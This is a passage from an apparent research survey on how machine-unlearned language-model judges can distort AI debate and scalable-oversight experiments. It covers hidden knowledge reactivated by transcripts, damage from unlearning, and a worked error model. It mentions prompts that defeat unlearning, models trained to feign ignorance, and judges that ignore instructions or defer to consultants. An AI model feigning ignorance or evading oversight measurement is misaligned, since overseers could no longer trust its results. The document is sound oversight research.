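A question in a debate rarely falls entirely inside or outside the forget set. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) designed the BLUR benchmark partly to test questions that mix forgotten material with other material. One of its tests places a question about forgotten material before a question about something else. For example, a model that has unlearned Harry Potter must say what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised, then name the kingdom of a character from a different series, *His Dark Materials*.

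The score measures how much of the original model's answer reappeared, in the same order, in the reply to the retained question. For NPO and the Harry Potter questions, it fell from 0.30 when the model was given the retained question alone to 0.15 when it was given both questions. For questions about famous people, it fell from 0.19 to 0.05.

The result concerns damage to retained knowledge. BLUR did not report whether the forgotten answers became more accurate when the questions appeared together, so it provides no direct evidence of reactivation. It also did not report the original model's score on the combined questions by the same measure. Some of the fall could occur because any model answering two questions may give less attention to the second.

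BLUR also took ordinary multiple-choice questions and replaced a wrong option with a term that was frequent in the WMDP unlearning material, leaving the right answer in place. This barely changed the accuracy of the model unlearned with gradient ascent, which went from 57.8% to 58.5%, but the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. An unlearned judge may thus react to forgotten vocabulary without recovering any facts, so a change in its verdicts would not be enough to show that knowledge had returned.

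### Inference from neighbouring facts

A model can lose a fact but retain others that imply it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Mount Fuji in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a different paper from the probing study of the same name. A model may no longer state that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but if it retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, someone can infer the lost fact from those two.

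The researchers used five methods to make Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each unlearn 200 facts from a large database of linked facts. For each fact, they searched the database for chains of up to three links that could support it. They then asked the unlearned model whether each link was true, allowing the replies "yes", "no" and "unknown". A link counted if the model's reply was "yes" with at most 1 bit of uncertainty, roughly the amount when two replies are equally likely.

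A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, saw only the surviving links and rated from 0 to 5 how firmly they implied the missing fact. The measure of unlearning was

effectiveness = average of (rating before − rating after) / rating before

An effectiveness of 1 means the fact no longer follows from anything the model affirms, and 0 means unlearning had no effect. Counting the neighbouring links usually lowered effectiveness by at least 20% compared with asking about the target fact alone. In one test of NPO on Llama, it fell from 0.69 to 0.59. In another, where unlearning had little effect to begin with, it fell from 0.18 to 0.01.

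In one of their cases, a model was no longer sure after unlearning that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it still affirmed that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owned the building. Another model, o4-mini, inferred the missing fact from these two links. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, because a property company can own buildings by many architects.

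The unlearned model did not draw the inference. A judge of that size might hold all the links and never connect them, but in a debate the debaters can connect them, and the judge only has to recognise each link as one it already holds. Whether this should count as leftover knowledge depends on where the experimenter drew the boundary of the forget set. A layperson also reasons from background facts, so removing all of them would make the judge less realistic. Wei and colleagues found that when unlearning left most nearby facts intact, the supporting links also tended to survive.

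Tests that require the unlearned model to reason give mixed results. Some of the questions Qian and colleagues wrote list several candidates and rule out all but one. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 72% on direct questions but by only 33% on these elimination questions. RMU had the opposite pattern, lowering accuracy by 22% on direct questions and 81% on elimination questions. A debate judge can also use elimination, because ruling out one of the two debaters' answers leaves the other. But narrowing the candidates also helps a model that lacks the knowledge, and the accuracy measure does not correct for guessing.

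### What a judge writes before its verdict

Reasoning models write out their working in a reasoning trace before they answer. *REDaCT* (2026) defines unlearning for such models as removing the influence of the forget set from the traces as well as the answers. Methods designed for older models often act only on the answers. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) applied RMU to an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and still found sensitive information in the traces for 19.7% of WMDP questions.

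In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (May 2026) tested whether a gap between trace and answer is always a measure of hidden knowledge. They taught a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model the lives of 60 invented authors, using training examples in which the trace restated the biography before the answer. They then applied NPO to the answers alone. To test the model, they gave it the first six words of a distinctive phrase about each author and asked it to complete the phrase.

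Before unlearning, the answers contained the full phrase every time. Afterwards, the answers contained it for 60% of the authors and the traces for 83%. In 12 of the 14 cases where only the trace contained the phrase, the answer repeated the opening words and stopped.

The researchers next replaced the model's trace with a short neutral sentence, or with nothing, and let it answer from there. They did this for two models they had trained identically except for the random seed.

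| What comes before the answer | Correct, first seed | Correct, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 60% | 68% |
| A short neutral sentence | 37% | 100% |
| Nothing | 20% | 98% |

With the first seed, the model needed its reasoning trace for many of its answers. With the second, it could complete almost every phrase without the trace and did worse with it. On another DeepSeek model, NPO did not reduce correct answers, and most outputs lacked the marker that ends a trace. The gap there was −0.92 or +0.92, depending on how the scoring software treated the missing marker.

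Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that a gap between trace and answer neither proves nor rules out hidden memories in the weights. They are right about the gap as a measurement, but the contents of a trace can still be informative. If a trace gives biographical details about an invented author whom the prompt barely describes, those details can only have come from the model's training. Under the definition of removal used earlier, that information is still in the weights, even if the model is reciting a memorised passage instead of recalling facts one by one.

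A debate judge that reasons before deciding writes its trace first, so a forgotten date that surfaces there becomes part of the text from which the judge reaches its verdict. The verdict may use the date or ignore it, and the two seeds show that a trace can affect the verdict in either direction. A closed-book test that requires an immediate answer is therefore a poor baseline for verdicts that follow several paragraphs of reasoning. The difference between the two scores could come from the judge's own writing, without any contribution from the debaters.

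### How a debate transcript resembles these prompts

Prompts designed to defeat unlearning can also recover suppressed knowledge from some models, but debaters can produce text with several of the features tested above without using such prompts. The badly damaged model that Xu and colleagues tested responded to none of their prompts. An ordinary debate lies somewhere between these two cases and shares features with every kind of prompt described here.

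| Feature of a debate | Closest experiment |
|---|---|
| Debaters restate the question in new words and surround it with other text | Rewording and filler text, Jang and colleagues |
| They repeat the terms on which the answer depends | Emphasis on key terms, Zhang, Qian and colleagues |
| They name related people, objects and events | Added names, Shah and colleagues |
| Over several rounds, each side urges the judge to doubt the other | Requests to reconsider and earlier conversation, Pan and Wang |
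| Their arguments mix the forgotten subject with general knowledge | Combined questions, Hu, Kale and colleagues |
| They join separate facts into a chain of inference | Neighbouring facts, Wei and colleagues |
| The judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict | Replaced traces, Li, Fan and Zhuang |

A debate also differs from all of these prompts in ways that could strengthen or weaken reactivation. One debater emphasises the terms that favour the wrong answer, and may name misleading associations as readily as the other names helpful ones. Both answers appear in the text from the start, so the judge only has to recognise the right one. Nobody has compared a debate transcript's effect on an unlearned model with the effects of these prompts.

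## How hidden knowledge can raise a judge's accuracy

Subtracting closed-book accuracy corrects only for knowledge that the judge shows in the closed-book test. Carro and colleagues describe this subtraction as the step that lets researchers attribute later improvements to the protocol. If unlearning has hidden the knowledge, however, the judge guesses in the closed-book test, and the subtraction doesn't account for what was hidden. When the transcript then brings the knowledge back, the judge answers from memory, and the experimenter records the right answer as uplift.

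For example, a remark that the WHO marks its founding every 7 April might lead an unlearned judge to recall 1948, but it would not help a judge that never learned the year. Both judges would score about 50% closed-book on a set of such questions, but only the unlearned judge would improve after hearing hints like this.

### A model of the error

Nobody has measured this effect in a debate. A simple model can still show which way the error runs and how large it could be. The model does not come from any published study, and its input values are made up. It needs four quantities:

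- r is the share of questions on which the judge has hidden knowledge of the answer.
- c is the share of those questions on which the transcript reactivates the knowledge.
- k is the judge's accuracy on the questions where that happens.
- d is the accuracy that the debate would give a judge with no knowledge of the answers.

The transcript reactivates knowledge on a share rc of all questions. The judge scores k on those and d on the rest, so its measured accuracy is

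A = rck + (1 − rc)d

If r = 0.6, c = 0.5, k = 0.95 and d = 0.60, the judge has hidden knowledge on 60 of every 100 questions, and the transcript restores half of it. The judge therefore answers 30 questions largely from memory and gets 28.5 of them right. On the other 70 it depends on the debaters and gets 42 right, for a total of 70.5%. Since the closed-book score was 50%, the experimenter reports an uplift of 20.5 points, whereas a judge without hidden knowledge would have gained 10.

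Hidden knowledge can raise the judge's accuracy even when the debate is useless. With d = 0.50, the debaters' arguments are no more informative than a coin toss, but the judge still scores 63.5%. The experimenter would report this as a 13.5-point uplift from the debate.

The error in the reported uplift is

A − d = rc(k − d)

The subtraction of d accounts for the reactivated questions that an ignorant judge would have got right anyway. The error is therefore largest for the least useful debates. If d were 0.90, the same hidden knowledge would add only 1.5 points. In an experiment comparing debate protocols, a true difference of 40 points between one with d = 0.50 and one with d = 0.90 would be measured as 28.

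Knowledge that is visible before the debate has the opposite effect. Suppose another judge knows the answers to the same 30 questions in every 100, but unlearning has not hidden them. It scores 63.5% closed-book and 70.5% after the debate. The uplift of 7 points is too low because there were fewer questions on which the debate could help. Both judges finish on 70.5%, but the experimenter underestimates the debate's value when the knowledge was visible beforehand and doubles it when the knowledge was hidden.

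Dividing the gain in accuracy by the room for improvement, as Khan and colleagues do, does not solve the problem. If a fully informed judge would score 95%, the unlearned judge appears to close 46% of the gap to that score (20.5 of 45 points), but the true figure is 22%.

### How realistic the numbers are

The product rc matters more than either factor alone, and some reactivation experiments allow a rough estimate of it. If a model either knows an answer for certain or guesses among four options, the share of questions it knows is its accuracy minus 0.25, divided by 0.75.

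By this measure, Pan and Wang's NPO version of Llama 3 8B retained 30% of the answers when asked to reconsider (47.8% accuracy). Their RMU version retained about 2%, and the ELM model that Jang and colleagues tested with filler text retained 43%. The example's rc of 0.3 is therefore within the range researchers have seen outside debates, although the NPO model was too damaged to serve as a judge.

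The value of k is less certain, because a judge that recalls an answer may not trust its memory over what it has just read. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, offer some evidence that models do trust their memory more. They gave thirteen model judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to mark the candidate by the reference. Then they swapped the reference for a wrong one. In one case they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with a person who had nothing to do with football. A judge that followed its instructions would now accept a candidate answer that matched the new name.

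On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the references were swapped. The drop nearly disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with the judge's own answer, so the judges could do the task and failed mainly when the reference contradicted that answer. Telling the judges to reason step by step did not fix the problem. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

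However, a judge can overrule a bare reference answer more easily than three rounds of argument. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 knew most of the answers, but its accuracy fell by about six points after it read debates. If k is 0.80 instead of 0.95, the judge in the example scores 66%, and the error falls from 10.5 points to 6.

The model also assumes that the debate would help an ignorant judge equally on all questions. That is doubtful, because the facts that survive unlearning may be those that appeared most often in the training text, and debaters are likely to argue best about those. In that case, the judge would have got more of the reactivated questions right without its memory than the model assumes, so the model overstates the error.

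### One score with several explanations

The experimenter sees only closed-book accuracy and accuracy after the debate, and these two numbers do not determine how much the debaters contributed. With k = 0.95, all the combinations in the table give 50% accuracy closed-book and 70.5% after the debate.

| Accuracy an ignorant judge would reach | Questions with reactivated knowledge | True uplift |
|---|---|---|
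| 70.5% | 0% | 20.5 points |
| 60% | 30% | 10 points |
| 50% | 46% | 0 points |

Larger samples would not help, because they make the two scores more precise without separating their causes.

The same ambiguity affects trends. A central hope for debate is that judges become more accurate as the debaters get stronger. Khan and colleagues found such a trend, and Kenton and colleagues found a weaker one. With an unlearned judge, the trend could have another cause, because a stronger debater names more of the relevant people, dates and events, and so may reactivate more of the judge's knowledge. Suppose that d stays at 0.55 for all debaters, but c rises from 0.3 with weak debaters to 0.6 with strong ones. The judge's accuracy then rises from 62.2% to 69.4%. On a graph, it would look as if better debaters make better-informed judges, although the only change is in how much the judge remembers.

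### Debate against consultancy

If an experiment compares debate with consultancy, both protocols use the same judge with the same hidden knowledge. The error from that knowledge would cancel out only if it were equal in both.

An ignorant judge should score about 50% in consultancy. If it agrees with the consultant 80% of the time, it will be right in 80% of the runs where the consultant defends the true answer and in 20% of the others, and the average is 50% whatever the rate of agreement. Applying the formula to both protocols, with the values used before, gives these results:

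| Reactivation | Debate | Consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 points |
| Half of the hidden knowledge in both | 70.5% | 63.5% | 7.0 points |
| Half in debate, 30% in consultancy | 70.5% | 58.1% | 12.4 points |

If debate and consultancy reactivate the judge's hidden knowledge equally, the measured advantage of debate shrinks, because the judge answers 30% of the questions from memory in both protocols and only the remaining 70% can show a difference. If consultancy reactivates less of it, the comparison shifts towards debate. The two effects balance when c in consultancy is about 0.39, or 78% of its value in debate. Below that, the measured advantage of debate is too large. In the conditions of the last row, a debate that was no better than guessing would beat consultancy by 5.4 points.

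Consultancy should reactivate less hidden knowledge than debate, because someone in a debate always argues for the true answer and brings up related facts, while a consultant does so in only half of the runs. If the transcript reactivates half of the hidden knowledge when someone defends the true answer and a tenth when nobody does, the average for consultancy is 30%, as in the table.

The gap between these two rates depends on what triggers the memory. Zhang and colleagues recovered answers by stressing terms already in the question, which a dishonest consultant would also have to use. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordinary models similarly recalled a stored formula because of the subject's vocabulary, not because they had analysed the numbers. If vocabulary is enough, a consultant defending the wrong answer will reactivate nearly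 as much knowledge as an honest one. If the judge needs the names of related people and events, as in some of the tests by Shah and colleagues, it will matter more which side the consultant defends.

The length of the arguments may have the opposite effect. Khan and colleagues limited every transcript to 900 words, so a consultant had 300 words per round and each debater had 150. An honest consultant therefore had twice as much space as an honest debater to mention something that triggers the judge's residual knowledge.

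The judge's tendency to agree with a consultant also distorts the comparison. The calculation for consultancy used d = 0.50 for every run, which assumes that a judge without the knowledge ignores the consultant and guesses at random. Suppose instead that it agrees with the consultant 80% of the time. When the consultant is right, the hidden knowledge that returns mostly confirms an answer the judge would have chosen anyway. It could correct the judge when the consultant is wrong, but little of it returns in those runs. If an honest consultant reactivates half of the hidden knowledge and a dishonest one reactivates a tenth, the judge scores 84.5% in the honest runs and 24.5% in the dishonest runs. The average is 54.5%, so debate appears to be 16 points better than consultancy, when its true advantage is 10.

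Judges do defer in this way. Kenton and colleagues found that when the consultant argued for the answer it believed, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong.

A low consultancy score is therefore weak evidence that a judge has no hidden knowledge. Khan and colleagues' model judge, for example, guessed when tested closed-book, then scored 54% in consultancy and 76% in debate. Suppose debate helped it only by reviving memories of the stories from its training data. Reviving the answers to about 60% of the questions would produce the debate score. If those memories returned only when someone defended the true answer, and the judge otherwise agreed with nine consultants out of ten, it would still score only about 51% in consultancy.

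Memory is a far-fetched explanation of these scores, because the stories were invented and the judge could not give the answers when asked. It is also unnecessary, because the human judges in the same study made large gains. But memory would be a much more natural explanation of such scores if the judge had unlearned a real subject.

### People who answered what they knew

The closest real case of judges' own knowledge being mistaken for successful oversight comes from an experiment with human judges. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer difficult questions while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. One task used exam questions from MMLU, and the other used stories from QuALITY with a five-minute limit, which was too short to read a story. On both tasks, people with the model's help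 scored about 10 points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Bowman and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that people can get reliable answers from an unreliable system.

Five people worked on each task. To limit the effect of what participants already knew, the researchers left out one person per task who did far better than the others without help. On MMLU, that person scored 84% alone, compared with 57% for the others, and also beat the model.

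The four who remained still knew a good deal. If they either knew an answer or guessed among four options, 57% corresponds to knowing about 43% of the answers. Suppose such a person gives those answers and copies the model on everything else, and that the model is right 65% of the time. The person will score 80%, well above the model, without having caught it in a single mistake. (The 65% is an illustrative figure, and the calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones the person does not.)

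Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts and found signs of this strategy. On MMLU, participants who ended up with the right answer sent the model an average of 4.52 messages, while those who ended up with the wrong one sent 5.60 (p = 0.013). Participants did best when they sent none. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, one would expect longer conversations to lead to the right answer more often. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, at 3.61 messages against 5.80, according to the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

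This pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where the averages were 4.53 and 4.54. Recchia and colleagues explain that the strategy did not help there because participants could not already know the answers to questions about stories they had no time to read.

The number of messages is an indirect measure. People probably ask more about hard questions, which they would also get wrong more often, and that alone could produce the MMLU result. The lack of a pattern on QuALITY is some evidence against this explanation, since those questions must also have varied in difficulty. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy likely contributed to the gains. Participants also beat the model on QuALITY, where the strategy cannot have been the reason.

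Their own experiments support the suspicion. They wrote two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, so that few participants could do much better than guess. The language model answered 75% of them correctly. In a preliminary study with 192 people, those who chatted with the model scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had copied its answers. Those who also saw a short argument for each side scored 73%, which did not differ significantly from the model's score.

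In the main study, 106 people each worked through 48 questions. They saw the model's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, and answered 73% or 74% correctly, depending on whether they also received research suggestions from the model. Neither study found the advantage over the model that Bowman and colleagues had seen. This is what one would expect if the participants' knowledge had produced much of that advantage, but the models, subjects and procedures also differed from the earlier experiment, so it is not a clean test of removing that knowledge.

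The participants' knowledge showed in their unaided scores, so Bowman and colleagues could exclude the two who knew too much. An unlearned judge with the same amount of hidden knowledge would have scored at chance unaided and stayed in the experiment.

Prior knowledge can also complicate comparisons between different kinds of judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debates about COVID-19 and reports 78.5% accuracy for language models given personas, against 70.1% for the corresponding people. It concludes that the models provide more reliable oversight. But a language model has read far more about the pandemic than most people, and Carro and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge is the likely reason models reached higher final scores than people in both studies.

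### Misjudging the gap between debaters and judge

Hidden knowledge can also mislead an experimenter about the conditions in which debate works. Researchers usually check that the judge is weaker than the debaters by testing each alone. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, the judge solved about 66% of the mathematics problems by itself, and the model in training began slightly below that and soon overtook it. Such a test measures the judge's accuracy on its own, which may differ from its accuracy while reading a transcript.

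*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows how poorly scores of this kind can predict the value of debate, even with ordinary judges. The critic in these experiments could agree or disagree with the proposed solution. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defended its own solution and there was no critic. The changes in accuracy in the table come from the researchers' later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

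| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change in accuracy, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +10.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +10.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.6 points |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.3 points (not significant) |
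| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | +0.6 points (not significant) |

The critic's advantage over the judge in telling right solutions from wrong ones predicted the results, but the gap between the judge and its debater did not. The smallest Qwen judge was 13 points behind its debater and gained nothing, while the larger one was less than 9 points behind and gained 7.6. In the small Qwen pairing, the critic was practically equal to a judge that saw only the solution at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and in the gpt-oss pairing it was slightly worse.

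These two judges also did less of their own checking once a critic appeared. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own verification in 82% of those from consultancy but 31% of those from debate. The judges in the successful pairings verified at least 91% of the time in debate.

The rule is based on only five pairings, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis. Their later results complicate it. The gpt-oss pairing, which had failed on code, gained 5 points on mathematics. Judges also repeated critics' mistakes. The larger Qwen judge's recall, which is the share of cases of a given kind that a judge classifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the difference, but the researchers now suspect that judges are often just accepting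 the critic's view. One reader also objected that a debate is not truly adversarial if the critic is free to agree with the proposer.

Still, the finding gives an experimenter a reason to care about the true size of the gap between judge and debaters. In the model, the debaters would score 95%, and the unlearned judge scores 45 points lower on the closed-book test. But the judge recovers 30% of the answers while it reads the transcript, so it would score 63.5% even if the arguments were worthless. That leaves a gap of only 31.5 points for the debaters to close. An experimenter who relied on the closed-book score would wrongly conclude that the experiment had tested whether debate can help a judge 45 points behind its debaters. Anyone who then used the protocol with a truly ignorant overseer would be relying on a result from an easier problem.

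### When hidden knowledge stays dormant

If c is zero, all of these errors vanish. The formula reduces to A = d, and the judge scores exactly as an ignorant judge would, however much knowledge remains in its weights. This is a real possibility, since Dingeto holds that prompts do not bring knowledge back after RMU or NPO, although they can after a model has been trained to feign ignorance.

Recovery by fine-tuning is evidence about r but does not establish the size of c. Fine-tuning restored nearly all of one RMU model's lost accuracy, but asking another RMU model to reconsider its answers had almost no effect, which suggests that c can be small even when r is large. Stressing key terms restored more answers, so c for RMU is probably above zero for some kinds of text.

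A debate transcript may even suppress the judge's knowledge. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* found that when a prompt contained worked examples, ordinary models followed the pattern in the examples even where a formula they had stored would have worked better. A debate provides arguments instead of numerical examples, but it also gives the judge an alternative to its own memory. If the judge merely repeats the more convincing debater, its hidden knowledge would barely affect its accuracy.

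An experimenter who rejected every judge that regained knowledge after fine-tuning could therefore discard some that would have given accurate results. But c depends on what the debaters write, so knowledge that stayed dormant in a judge during debates between weak models might resurface in the same judge when stronger models debate.

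## How unlearning can lower a judge's accuracy

The accuracy model in the previous section assumes that when no hidden knowledge returns, an unlearned judge learns as much from a debate as an ignorant judge would. The unlearned judge may learn less, because unlearning changes how it processes text on the forgotten subject, and almost every line of the debate is on that subject. Someone who has never heard of Concorde can still follow an argument about supersonic flight, but an unlearned model may not be able to. Its accuracy after the debate would then be lower than an ignorant judge's.

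### Facts supplied in the prompt

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested whether unlearned models can use a forgotten fact when the prompt states it. They taught Gemma 2B and Qwen3 8B about TOFU's invented authors, then made the models unlearn 5% of that material. Each model answered questions about the forgotten authors twice, first from the question alone and then with a sentence added to the prompt that gave the answer. A separate language model graded the replies, and a human annotator agreed with 97.5% of its grades in a sample of 120.

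One question was where Hina Ameen grew up. The prompt included the answer, Karachi, but Gemma answered Tokyo after NPO and produced gibberish after RMU. The table gives the share of correct replies for three methods, including UNDIAL, which trains the model towards altered answers instead of penalising the original ones. The last column gives the results after Peng and colleagues added a new term to the training objective.

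| Method and model | Question alone | Answer in the prompt | Answer in the prompt, new term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Gemma | 19% | 81% | 98% |
| NPO, Qwen3 | 14% | 84% | 95% |
| RMU, Gemma | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| RMU, Qwen3 | 0% | 5% | 97% |
| UNDIAL, Gemma | 39% | 82% | 98% |
| UNDIAL, Qwen3 | 38% | 97% | 98% |

Gradient ascent and gradient difference also reduced Gemma's score to nearly zero when the prompt contained the answer. RMU scrambles the activations for any text about the forgotten authors, so the sentence about Karachi reaches the later layers as noise. NPO lowers the probability of the correct answer, and Peng and colleagues argue that it does so even when the prompt contains that answer.

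The new term is

context term = average of KL(P ‖ P₀)

P is the model's distribution over replies when the prompt includes the answer, and P₀ is the original model's distribution for the same prompt. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from P₀ and is zero when they match. Adding the KL term restored almost all of the lost ability. Accuracy when the model saw only the question rose by at most six points, and general performance hardly changed.

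These figures probably overstate how well the remedy works, since the training and test prompts came from the same forget set. When the researchers put the evidence in a longer, noisier paragraph, Gemma with RMU and the new term scored 60.5%, far above the 1% it scored without the term but well below 99%. Repeating a sentence from the prompt is also much easier than weighing two arguments.

The test that most resembles a debate put a true statement and a contradictory one in the same prompt. Without the new term, Gemma gave the right answer 57.5% of the time after NPO, 60% after UNDIAL and 0.5% after RMU. With the term, the scores were 65%, 84.5% and 65%. A model never trained on information about the authors should be right about half the time, unless the wording or position of the true statement reveals the answer. This test did not include such a model, so it is unclear how much of the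 84.5% came from knowledge in the weights.

Some of that knowledge may have come from the new term, which trains the model to give the true answer when the prompt states it but never does the same for a false answer. For the WHO's founding, it would train a model to answer 1948 after reading 1948, but not 1949 after reading 1949. The weights would then depend on the right answer, so a judge might favour 1948 when a debater mentioned it. Using the term to repair the judge's reading could bring back the error that unlearning was supposed to prevent.

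### Text that disrupts other questions

A judge also needs general knowledge and reasoning from outside the forget set. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) placed a WMDP question on a forgotten subject before an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. Their method, also called RA², moves the activations for forgotten text towards those of nearby ordinary text instead of towards a random vector.

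| Model | MMLU question alone | After text on a forgotten subject |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, original | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, RA² | 56.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, RMU | 57.3% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, RA² | 66.6% | 50.6% |

In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. When the same question followed an introduction containing terms such as "biosecurity", the model answered "This is a saaaa". This is consistent with Pan and Wang's finding that conversations about biology more than halved an RMU model's score on general knowledge.

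A single word in a question can make an unlearned model fail. Peleg and colleagues asked a model which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". After RMU, the model just repeated the word "Answer". It did this whenever "Challenger" was capitalized, but not when the word was in lower case. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports that the two-word phrases most typical of the forgotten documents lowered accuracy the most when they appeared in unrelated questions. Debaters on either side can hardly avoid such phrases.

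### Collapse under gradient ascent

Gradient ascent can destroy a model's ability to write or reason about anything. In experiments by Ling and colleagues, it reduced Zephyr's MMLU score from 58.1% to 27.0%, about the level of guessing.

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2025) measured how unlearning affects a model's writing. They had Llama 2 7B unlearn invented private information, using a retain term to protect the rest. GPT-4o then rated the fluency of the model's answers from 1 to 5.

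| Model | Fluency, forgotten questions | Fluency, retained questions | Retained knowledge still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.90 | 4.99 | 98% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.01 | 1.39 | 6% |
| NPO | 1.12 | 3.76 | 45% |

Perplexity, a common automatic measure of text quality, did not detect the collapse into repetition. It is low when a language model can easily predict a text, so low values usually indicate fluent writing. On forgotten questions, it fell from 8.60 for the original model's answers to 1.33 after gradient ascent, because repeated text is easy to predict.

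An experimenter who read a few verdicts from such a judge would discard it, but milder damage is harder to notice. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) applied gradient ascent without a retain term to Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 different forget sets of Wikipedia passages. Multiple-choice accuracy fell by 9.3 points for the forgotten passages, 3.6 points for other passages on the same subject and 2.9 points for passages on different subjects. The model still worked, but the accuracy loss outside the forget set was about a third as large as the intended loss.

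### Suppression of seemingly unrelated entities

Unlearning can damage a model's knowledge even of subjects far from the one removed. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied entities such as people, companies and medical terms. They unlearned one group of entities and measured how well the model could still describe others that it represented with overlapping patterns of activations. They used gradient ascent and NPO on two models and scored the descriptions from 0 to 1.

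The scores for these other entities fell by 0.331 on average, although they were not targets of the unlearning. Scores for a control group fell by 0.082. Unlearning the same number of randomly chosen entities instead lowered the first group's scores by only 0.052.

The names of the linked entities had little in common, with an average overlap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their meanings were more alike, with a similarity score of 0.66, so calling the entities "unrelated" is a little too strong. After one such run, a model asked what Nintendo is repeated the word "known", but more often it fluently described the wrong thing.

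An experimenter choosing a forget set by subject would not look for overlaps, so 0.331 is probably far more than a typical judge would lose. The random selection is a better guide to that loss, though Li, Zhu and colleagues did not check that it produced as much forgetting. Even a small loss could matter if a debater makes a comparison with something outside the subject, because a judge with a confident but false idea of that thing may reject a sound argument.

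### Why general benchmarks miss the damage

Researchers often use MMLU to check that unlearning has left a model's other abilities intact. It covers dozens of subjects, so few of its questions are closely related to any one forget set. If 1% of the questions were closely related and the model now got all of them wrong, its score would fall by at most one percentage point. MMLU questions also don't include any text on the forgotten subject, whereas a debate judge reads pages of such text before giving a verdict.

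Peleg and colleagues found that unlearning can damage related knowledge with little change in a model's MMLU score. They had Llama 3.2 3B unlearn four topics in turn, then tested it on closely related facts it was supposed to retain, such as the year of the Challenger shuttle's first flight. After NPO, accuracy on these questions fell from 44% to 24%, while the MMLU score went from 58.0% to 58.2%. After gradient difference, accuracy on these questions was 17.3% and the MMLU score was 57.2%. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also reports that unlearning harms performance on retained examples more when the model represents them similarly to the forget set.

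Two versions of RA² scored about the same on the usual tests but very differently after reading text on a forgotten subject. Ling and colleagues created the second version by reversing the direction in which their method moves the activations. The reversed version scored 29.5% on the forgotten biology questions and 57.1% on MMLU, compared with 29.3% and 56.6% for the normal version. When MMLU questions followed text on a forgotten subject, the reversed version scored 24.0% and the normal version 43.0%.

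Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, wrote new questions for each forget set instead of relying on a fixed benchmark. They built harmless questions from keywords in the forgotten material, and the answers to up to 75.2% of these received the lowest possible quality rating. For a second set of questions, on more distant subjects, the share reached 98.7%. The second figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers trained a model to find questions that would get bad answers and kept the worst cases.

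### Two errors in one score

Damage of this kind lowers the judge's accuracy after a debate, while reactivated knowledge raises it. Suppose that a debate would bring a truly ignorant judge to 60%. An unlearned judge follows the arguments less well, and they would bring it only to 54%. But the transcript also reactivates its knowledge on 15% of the questions, and it gets 95% of those right. Its measured accuracy is

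0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.54 ≈ 0.60

The closed-book score is 50%, so the experimenter correctly reports an uplift of 10 points. Nothing in the result suggests that the judge answered some questions from memory and misread the arguments on others.

The figures are invented, but a loss of six points is plausible. In tests by Ling and colleagues, text on a forgotten subject reduced accuracy above chance by 86% for the RMU version of Zephyr and by 40% for the RMU version of Qwen3. If a debate judge lost the same proportions of the 10 points it should gain, its accuracy would fall by 4 to 9 points. This estimate is rough because judging a debate is a different task from answering an unrelated question after a distracting text.

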